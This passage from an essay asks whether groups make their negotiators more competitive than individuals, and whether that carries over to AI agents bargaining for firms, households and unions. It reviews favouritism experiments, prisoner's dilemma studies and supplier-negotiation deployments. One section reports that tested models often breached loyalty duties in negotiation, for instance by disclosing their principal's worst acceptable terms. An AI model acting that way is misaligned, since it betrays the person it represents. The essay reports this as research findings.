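Conformity of this kind resembles the ingroup-favouring norm that Wildschut and colleagues proposed for people, but the two may work differently. Accountability made the women in cubicles give more weight to what they thought their side wanted, but not to what they thought the others had done. Chen's invented logs showed how agents had divided points, but not what anyone approved of. Another of Chen's experiments suggests that expressed approval affects some models too. After a member of their group had cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models almost always gave up a point to disavow the cheater. When the rest of the group excused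 the cheating, agents on three models did so 56 to 81 percentage points less often.

Hostility from the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. When the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. If models feared rival groups as people seem to, the attacks should have increased favouritism in more of them.

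Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested six much smaller models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, that are far less capable than today's leading ones. Twenty agents interacted for 500 turns and could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip about one another. All six models treated their own group better, but only when they could see the group labels. Rationing the most generous acts did not increase the bias, although theories of group conflict predict that scarcity makes groups more hostile. According to Chen, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) also tracked such bias over time.

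### Why favouritism is not a discontinuity effect

When the agents in Lee's simulations could see the labels, they changed who received their friendly acts but did not choose more hostile ones. This shows favouritism, but not that belonging to a group made the agents more competitive.

Favouritism can rise without any increase in competition. Suppose an agent without a group keeps four points and gives three to each of two strangers. After joining a group, it keeps nothing, gives seven points to a fellow member and still gives three to an outsider. Favouritism has risen from zero to four points, but the outsider is no worse off. This is plausible because most of Chen's models kept much less for themselves once they had a history with others.

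Conversely, GPT-6 Astra might divide points evenly between insiders and outsiders but break an agreement when three users would share the gain. Chen's experiments can't rule this out, because the agents acted on their own behalf and no one else shared in what they kept. The recipients also couldn't retaliate, so the agents had no reason to fear them.

Models can also reproduce favouritism when they imitate people. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found this with simulated American partisans. However, this finding shows how well a model predicts people rather than how it acts for a group.

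### Teams of models in a prisoner's dilemma

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a direct test. They ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments, each with six copies of one model. The models were Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B, all small open-weight models from 2025. They labelled the choices "action a" and "action b" in the prompts so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the models.

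In the first kind of tournament, each agent played every other agent and had to aim for the highest personal score. In the second, the six agents formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest group score. In the third, they played members of both teams and aimed for both scores. Each agent always chose without consulting its team. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

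| | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal score, against everyone | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Group score, against the other team | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both scores, against everyone | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke emphasise the last row, where two of the three models cooperated more when there was rivalry between teams. But they also report that the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. Under the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, by 1 point if the teammate cooperates and by 3 if it competes. The same two models also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when the prompt hid the opponent's team, but this isn't clear evidence of goodwill towards rivals because two of an agent's five opponents were teammates.

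The first two rows are more relevant to a discontinuity effect, and they show little sign of the one found in people. Acting for a group made no difference to Qwen3, made Phi-4 less cooperative and made Cogito more cooperative. In the first round of a match, before the opponent had done anything to retaliate against, Phi-4 cooperated 29 per cent of the time under both goals, and Qwen3's rate was also practically the same under both.

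This is only weak evidence against it. Each figure comes from just five tournaments, and the agents with a group goal also faced fewer opponents and knew that the teams were rivals. Agents with either goal were told to aim for the "highest" score, which may encourage them to outdo others whether or not they have a team. The three models also differed in how well they understood the game. Cogito did worst on questions about the rules and its opponent's behaviour, so its high cooperation may have had little to do with strategy.

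### How cooperative models are to begin with

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies comparing language models with people in strategic games. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the models usually cooperated more than people did. The only cooperation rates Teo could verify for the prisoner's dilemma are 65 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 37 per cent for people, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

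Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models released up to early 2026 and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore see a larger change in behaviour than the difference psychologists find between individuals and groups.

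Whether models are more cooperative than people also depends on which human experiments they are compared with. The human figure of 37 per cent comes from one-round games, whereas Affonso's models played repeated ones. In the American experiments on the discontinuity effect, which mostly had ten rounds and let opponents talk, individuals cooperated about 85 per cent of the time, more than any of Affonso's models.

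If a model already competes often when acting for itself, an experiment can detect only a small increase when it acts for a group, but the high baseline isn't evidence about whether the model would change. GPT-5 Nano competes so often that acting for a group could hardly make it compete more, whereas a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time could show a large increase.

### When several agents discuss a decision

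A firm might also let several agents confer before they act. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models' answers to moral dilemmas when they worked alone and after they had discussed them in pairs or threes. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit more people, all six gave answers that were more accepting of the harm in a group.

The paper gives two possible reasons, with opposite implications for a prisoner's dilemma. Discussion may make models less sensitive to norms, in which case a group of them might break an agreement more readily. Or it may make them more impartial, in which case they should cooperate more, because competing hurts the other side more than it helps their own. The paper's dilemmas had no opponent, so they can't show which would happen.

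Discussion may also shift models' views less than people's. Human groups often end up with a stronger version of the view they started with. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), the average shift among model agents was only −0.09 points on the rating scale across 24 configurations. But *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences. These effects varied unevenly with the number of agents, so a result for three agents may not hold for ten.

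### What a direct test would need

An agent's principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Research on agents with principals has asked other questions. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), for example, measures whether an agent stays loyal to the one principal who briefed it while it deals with another party. A test of the discontinuity effect would have to vary the number of principals and the number of agents separately, which gives four basic arrangements:

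- one agent acting for one user;
- one agent acting for three users;
- three agents who discuss and decide jointly for one user;
- three agents who discuss and decide jointly for three users.

A fifth arrangement would tell a single agent to earn points for itself. This is the closest match to a lone human player, but a model can't spend its points, so "for itself" may be little more than another instruction. One agent with one user is therefore the better baseline.

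The payoffs per user should be the same in every arrangement. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, mutual cooperation would earn each user 105 points, whether that user was alone or one of three. The prompt should give only the payoffs per user, because larger totals might themselves change the agent's choice. Chen cites work by Huynh and colleagues in which scaling the payoffs changed how much models cooperated.

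The sides in the main comparison should also be equal in size. If an agent for three users competes against an agent for one, its users gain 210 points in total and the opponent's user loses 100, so an agent that only wanted the largest total for everyone would compete. Between equal sides, competing always lowers the total, so this motive can't explain competing or be confused with greed or fear. Unequal pairings are still worth running afterwards, as in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, to separate the effect of acting for a group from the effect of facing one.

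Small differences in wording could produce what looks like the full gap between individuals and groups. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from published results that presenting a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises models' cooperation by 31 percentage points, nearly as much as the average gap between American individuals and groups. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the wording of a pre-filled default choice mattered more than which model received it. The two prompts should therefore differ only in saying "your user" or "your three users", and should avoid "team", which pushed the label effect to its maximum in two of Chen's models. Each prompt needs several rewordings so that the result does not depend on one phrase.

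The description of the opponent must stay the same too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling a model how similar its opponent is can induce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For group discussion, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) gives a usable prompt, which asks agents what strategy "the group should adopt". A lone agent would need an equivalent prompt to think first, or the test would confuse the effect of discussion with that of extra reasoning.

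An experiment should vary accountability separately from the number of users. Some agents would be told that their own users will read and question the decision, some that the opponent's users will, and some that nobody will. Agents with a single user need the same three versions, because otherwise an effect of expecting to be questioned could be mistaken for an effect of having a group.

Each agent should play a series of matches with a new opponent every time, and no match should have a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds in Affonso's games and never in the tenth, so a known ending would make it hard to separate concern for a group from calculation about the last round. Half the agents should receive a record of their earlier matches and half should not, to show whether experience makes groups of models more cooperative, as it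 did Cooper and Kagel's teams. Some opponents should follow a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, because when two copies of a model play each other, a small change in one alters the behaviour of both.

Two variations of the game would help identify the agents' motives. One adds a safe option to withdraw. The other is a single-round game in which the agent sees that its opponent has already cooperated, so it has no need to defend itself. Each agent should also state its choice privately before a group discussion, and some groups should combine different models, because three copies of the same model may agree from the start and have no one to persuade.

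| Explanation | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to one's own side | A lone agent competes more for three users than for one, above all when they will question it | The number of users makes no difference, even when they will question the agent |
| Fear | The gap closes when agents can withdraw safely | The gap stays as large when they can withdraw |
| Greed | Agents for three users more often exploit an opponent that has already cooperated | The gap disappears once the opponent has cooperated |
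| Encouragement in discussion | Agents for three users compete more after talking than their private choices would predict | Joint decisions just follow the majority of private choices |
| Better understanding | Discussion increases competition in single rounds and reduces it in long matches, even for one user | Discussion increases competition in long matches against tit-for-tat too |
| Conformity to observed behaviour | The gap shrinks or reverses after a log in which groups cooperate with each other | The gap is the same whatever the log shows |

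The test would need roughly 390 independent matches per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points when agents cooperate about half the time. That would be a huge undertaking with people but is small compared with Chen's 3.3 million model calls. Covering enough models and wordings would be harder, since thousands of runs of a single prompt would mostly show how one model responds to that prompt.

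## AI agents acting for firms, households and collectives

Companies and individuals already use AI agents to bargain for them. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had agents trade its employees' belongings. The retailer Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI to negotiate with suppliers. Human representatives bargain differently depending on their instructions and whom they answer to, so it may matter who writes an AI agent's instructions, who shares the gain and who reviews the result.

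### One agent for each employee

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 employees in San Francisco, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Each agent traded for one employee, who received the gains. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, the employees reviewed the deals and met to hand over the goods.

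This arrangement lacked most of what makes human groups competitive. Nobody else had a stake in an employee's trades, and employees were trading with colleagues. One employee asked for a friendly agent because he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the deals averaged close to 4. This is consistent with the discontinuity effect, but no agent in the market acted for a group, so there was nothing to compare it with.

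Other employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The choice of model mattered more. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, each employee's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and of Haiku's at 4.06.

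Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model an agent ran on made more difference than its instructions. So if a firm's agent gets better prices than a private person's, the firm may simply be paying for a better model.

### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues. About 20 per cent of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because paying people to negotiate would have cost more than it gained. Walmart now uses a chatbot to negotiate with these suppliers' human staff. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article from a supply-chain association, reports that the chatbot has precise limits on what it may concede. The chatbot reached deals with 68 per cent of the participating suppliers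 and saved Walmart 3 per cent on average.

Companies differ in how closely they supervise such systems. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three arrangements. Walmart's system agrees terms without human approval when restocking cheap, frequently bought goods. At Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone's semi-autonomous system can adjust terms within set limits, while people make the critical decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies are still working out how much authority to give the software.

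| | Project Deal | Walmart | Maersk and Vodafone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | Claude, from an interview with the employee | Staff, who set limits in advance | Staff, who set limits in advance |
| Who shares the gain | One employee | The company | The company |
| Who reviews the result | The employee, after the market has closed | Nobody, for routine deals within the limits | Staff, before the important decisions |

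The published results can't show which of these agents bargains more competitively, because Project Deal's agents bargained with one another over second-hand goods, while Walmart's chatbot negotiates supply terms with people. A saving of 3 per cent need not come at the suppliers' expense, since a supplier may willingly lower its price in return for faster payment.

### How toughness can enter through the prompt

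Controlled experiments give a better idea of what instructions can do. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent took turns to propose a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Most of the 9,840 negotiations gave each agent a patience value, which set how much a profit lost for every round of delay:

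value of a deal = profit × patience^(round − 1).

A profit of $100 agreed in the third round is worth $81 to an agent with a patience of 0.9, but only $16 to one with a patience of 0.4. The impatient agent therefore has a strong reason to concede early.

When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, buyers got 70.9 per cent of the surplus, the total profit that the deal created for both sides. When the values were reversed, buyers got 40.2 per cent. Game theory predicts about 91 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second, so the models divided the surplus more evenly than predicted.

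Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. But all the factors in that calculation together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation, so patience explained about 14 per cent of the total. The calculation left out which company had made the model, although buyers' average share ranged from 40 per cent for OpenAI's models to 70 per cent for Alibaba's.

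Each agent also knew the other's patience value, whereas a firm would normally keep its instructions secret. More patience did not always lead to better results. In one analysis, the opponent's patience was 0.9 and the side giving the instructions lost equally little from delay. Every seller model did best on average with a patience of 0.9, but five of the nine buyer models did better with a lower value. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when each side adjusts its instructions in response to the other's, as competing firms presumably would.

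### What people do to an agent's offers

Toughness might also enter or leave when a person checks what the agent proposes. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The chips had different values for different players, so a trade could benefit both sides, and each player earned a bonus for their own gains. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

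- an Advisor, which suggested a move that the player could change;
- a Coach, which commented on a move that the player had drafted;
- a Delegate, which moved for the player, who could not veto the result.

Players could ignore the help on any turn. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible joint gains. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = .033), and it was no longer significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = .10), so the result is suggestive at best. Even so, more players would have chosen the Advisor for another game (44 per cent) than the Delegate (19 per cent).

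Zhu and colleagues argue that people filtered out good proposals. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5 per cent changed their own offer after hearing from the Coach. People tend to favour small, even trades, such as one chip for one chip, which leave some possible gains unclaimed.

The published averages only partly support this explanation. Trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created about 506 units of joint gain in the Advisor games and 526 in the Delegate games, while trades that players proposed without help created about 420 and 578. Nearly nine tenths of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor came from trades that no AI had proposed, which editing can't directly explain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers encouraged other players to make better ones,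 but they acknowledge that skilled bargainers may also have chosen to play those games by hand.

The edits are still informative about human review. They made many trades more cautious, and a reviewer's caution can reduce what both sides gain even if the reviewer isn't trying to drive a harder bargain.

### From human groups to AI agents

The experiments on people suggest five ways a group might make its agent more competitive, but each requires at least one step that nobody appears to have measured.

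| Mechanism | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust by the counterpart | Human representatives see more selfishness than individuals do in much the same behaviour | People expect a group's agent to be tougher than one person's |
| Instructions drafted in discussion | Competitive members have more influence in human groups, and agents' patience affects how they divide a surplus | Groups write tougher instructions than individuals do |
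| Duty to the group | Accountable group members compete more, and agents often breach duties to a single principal | An agent favours a group more strongly than it favours one person |
| Review by constituents | Accountable leaders compete more than individuals, and people change some of an agent's offers | Review by a group makes its agent tougher |
| Misread moves | Errors seem to harm human representatives more than individuals, and weak models agree to bad deals by mistake | A group's agent is slower to forgive an error |

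The few figures on suppliers do not suggest distrust. Pactum, which makes Walmart's negotiation software, reports that 82 per cent of suppliers in one campaign preferred the software to a human negotiator. But Pactum has an interest in publishing such figures, and suppliers may like the software for its convenience rather than because they trust it.

The missing step about instructions seems the most important, because instructions could carry a group's competitiveness to the other side even if the model itself behaved the same however many people it was acting for. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied between human principals. Researchers could test this step cheaply by asking individuals and groups of three to write instructions for the same negotiation, with the same stakes per person, and having one model carry out all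 of them.

An AI agent presumably has no sense of duty like a daughter's, but its developers can train it to be loyal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models against the legal duties of a human agent as they negotiated refunds, bills and deposits for one simulated person. In 48 per cent of the agreements, the agent had breached at least one duty, for instance by revealing the worst terms its principal would accept. Such lapses help the opponent, so these agents showed too little loyalty rather than too much. Developers are also trying to decide how far loyalty should go. Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

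Errors may matter less as models improve. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the best. The other side can mistake such an error for generosity, so it might see a return to normal terms at the next renewal as a betrayal.

### Firms

A purchasing manager who sets an agent's limits resembles an accountable representative more than a member of a laboratory group. She probably gains little from a 3 per cent saving on packaging, so shared self-interest may be weak. But she has to justify the result to her superiors, and as Revilla and Saenz point out, the company rather than the software is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Both give her a reason to set strict limits before the agent contacts any supplier. If she does, her accountability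 affects how the agent negotiates, even though the agent itself doesn't fear disapproval.

Her superiors can easily measure savings, while damage to a relationship may take years to show. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a Thunderbird business-school case on the pilots at Walmart and Maersk, mentions both cost savings and difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships. Toughness may not have caused the difficulty, since suppliers may just have missed talking to a person.

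Large firms may also cause suppliers to misjudge them. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, clients can set different limits for each region, product category or business unit. A supplier who gets generous terms from one unit and a flat refusal from another might reasonably suspect bad faith, even if the units just have different budgets.

On the other hand, firms using AI agents have far more chances to learn than most human groups. Teams in Cooper and Kagel's experiment became cooperative after several matches against new opponents, and Walmart's chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. What a firm learns from these negotiations depends on how it defines success. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. It may have found terms that suited both sides, or learned how much the supplier would concede.

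### Households

Claims about households are inferences, because the main experiments used groups of strangers, usually students, and none of the AI studies described above had a couple or family act as one side.

Families differ from those groups in ways that could make their representatives more or less competitive. Relatives will live with the result, and with one another, for years, which may strengthen the wish to please their own side. But they also know one another well, so they may be less likely than the women in cubicles to overestimate how competitive the others are.

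One member of a household will often handle the agent. Walmart's planned controls for shoppers' AI agents include individual profiles and spending limits, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI*. A mother who writes the instructions alone, without anyone asking about them, is in much the same position as the deciders with a silent partner, who behaved much like individuals. If the whole family writes the instructions together, whoever wants to bargain hard can say that everyone needs the money.

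A household agent may also have trouble learning what its principal wants. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their owner 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A couple with different tastes would presumably be harder to represent. Liu's tests include disputes between roommates, but the roommates are on opposite sides. An agent acting for both against a landlord would have to decide what to do when one wants to settle and the other doesn't. It could keep to whichever roommate's limit is stricter, which would be safe for both but make them harder to deal with than either would be alone.

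### Collectives

Tenants' unions and farmers' cooperatives are most like the groups in the experiments, because their members share the result and may vote on how to pursue it. Members who vote on an agent's instructions resemble the Southampton students, who competed more when they expected a binding majority vote. The difference is that the agent acts between the vote and the outcome.

Members could also choose between several agents, much as voters choose between candidates. In the climate game, voters tended to keep representatives who had contributed little. Union members might likewise prefer the agent that looks toughest, especially if they can't judge which one serves them best. The employees in Project Deal could hardly tell a good agent from a weaker one.

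Whether members prefer warm or dominant agents could depend on whether they compare results across all negotiations or only completed deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often than cold ones, which earned them more points overall in negotiations over several issues. But in completed deals, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more.

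A union that compares only the terms of completed deals will therefore tend to choose a dominant agent, even if a warm one would earn more once failed talks are counted. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an extreme case from the competition, an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value.

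An AI agent can leave a complete transcript, so its negotiations are easier to review than a human negotiator's. The transcript's effect may depend on whether the other members or the landlord will read it, as with votes in human groups.

### A family and a heating firm renew a contract

Suppose the bakery family renews its boiler contract with a heating firm every year, and each side uses an AI agent to negotiate. A year's service costs the firm €200 and is worth €320 to the family, so a deal creates a surplus of €120, and the price determines how they split it. Before the talks, each side tells its agent to be either flexible or tough.

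Two flexible agents quickly agree on a price of €260, and each side gains €60. When a tough agent faces a flexible one, the tough agent gets €80, the flexible one gets €35, and the remaining €5 is lost through delay. Two tough agents fail to agree one time in five and otherwise split the surplus evenly, so each side gets €48 on average. The table lists the family's gain first.

| | Firm's agent is flexible | Firm's agent is tough |
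|---|---|---|
| Family's agent is flexible | €60, €60 | €35, €80 |
| Family's agent is tough | €80, €35 | €48, €48 |

The figures are invented, but the tough agent's share of the €115 is close to the share that patient buyers obtained in Liang and Xu's experiment. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Tough instructions earn the family €20 more than flexible ones if the firm's agent is flexible and €13 more if it is tough, and likewise for the firm. Each side therefore does better with a tough agent, whatever the other does. But if both agents are tough, the joint gain falls from €120 to €96, and each side gets €12 less than if both were flexible.

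Being a family may affect the instructions, because whoever proposes toughness can present the extra €20 as a gain for everyone, although it is worth less than €7 to each of the three. At the firm, a manager who reviews only completed contracts will see an average gain of €60 whether both agents are tough or both are flexible. She won't see that a fifth of negotiations end without a contract when both are tough.

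The prospect of further renewals changes the calculation. If one side's toughness this year makes both sides tough in every later year, it gains €20 now and loses €12 a year afterwards. With a probability *r* of another renewal each year, flexible instructions are worth keeping when

12*r* / (1 − *r*) > 20, or *r* > 0.625.

A family that expects to stay with the firm for years should therefore prefer flexible instructions, provided it believes the firm will too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a family that plans to move next spring.

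Suppose that in the third year a software error makes the firm's agent open with an absurd price and refuse to change it. Each side will average €57.50 a year if both agents play tit-for-tat, only slightly less than €60, but €48 if both play grim trigger. The family could avoid either outcome by telling its agent to ask whether the price was a mistake before responding to it.

AI agents could weaken the discontinuity effect in such dealings. The family's agent will not have to live with relatives who dislike the deal, and it can follow a forgiving rule without abandoning it in anger. Liang and Xu's models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. If the family lets the agent act alone, nobody can reject a good proposal at the last minute out of caution.

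But people still write the instructions and judge the results, which is when human groups tend to become competitive. An agent that reliably follows instructions will carry out tough ones as well as flexible ones, without the second thoughts that might lead a person to settle. A firm can also apply one set of instructions to thousands of customers. If the heating firm in this example and 10,000 families all used tough agents, the firm would lose 2,000 contracts that would have benefited both sides.

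The effect seems more likely to persist because of the people behind the agent than because of the model. There is reasonably good evidence that instructions can change the outcome, at least for patience, but how a model responds to having several principals is unknown. Before anyone discusses the money, each member of the family could privately write down how hard the agent should bargain, which would give the family some protection.
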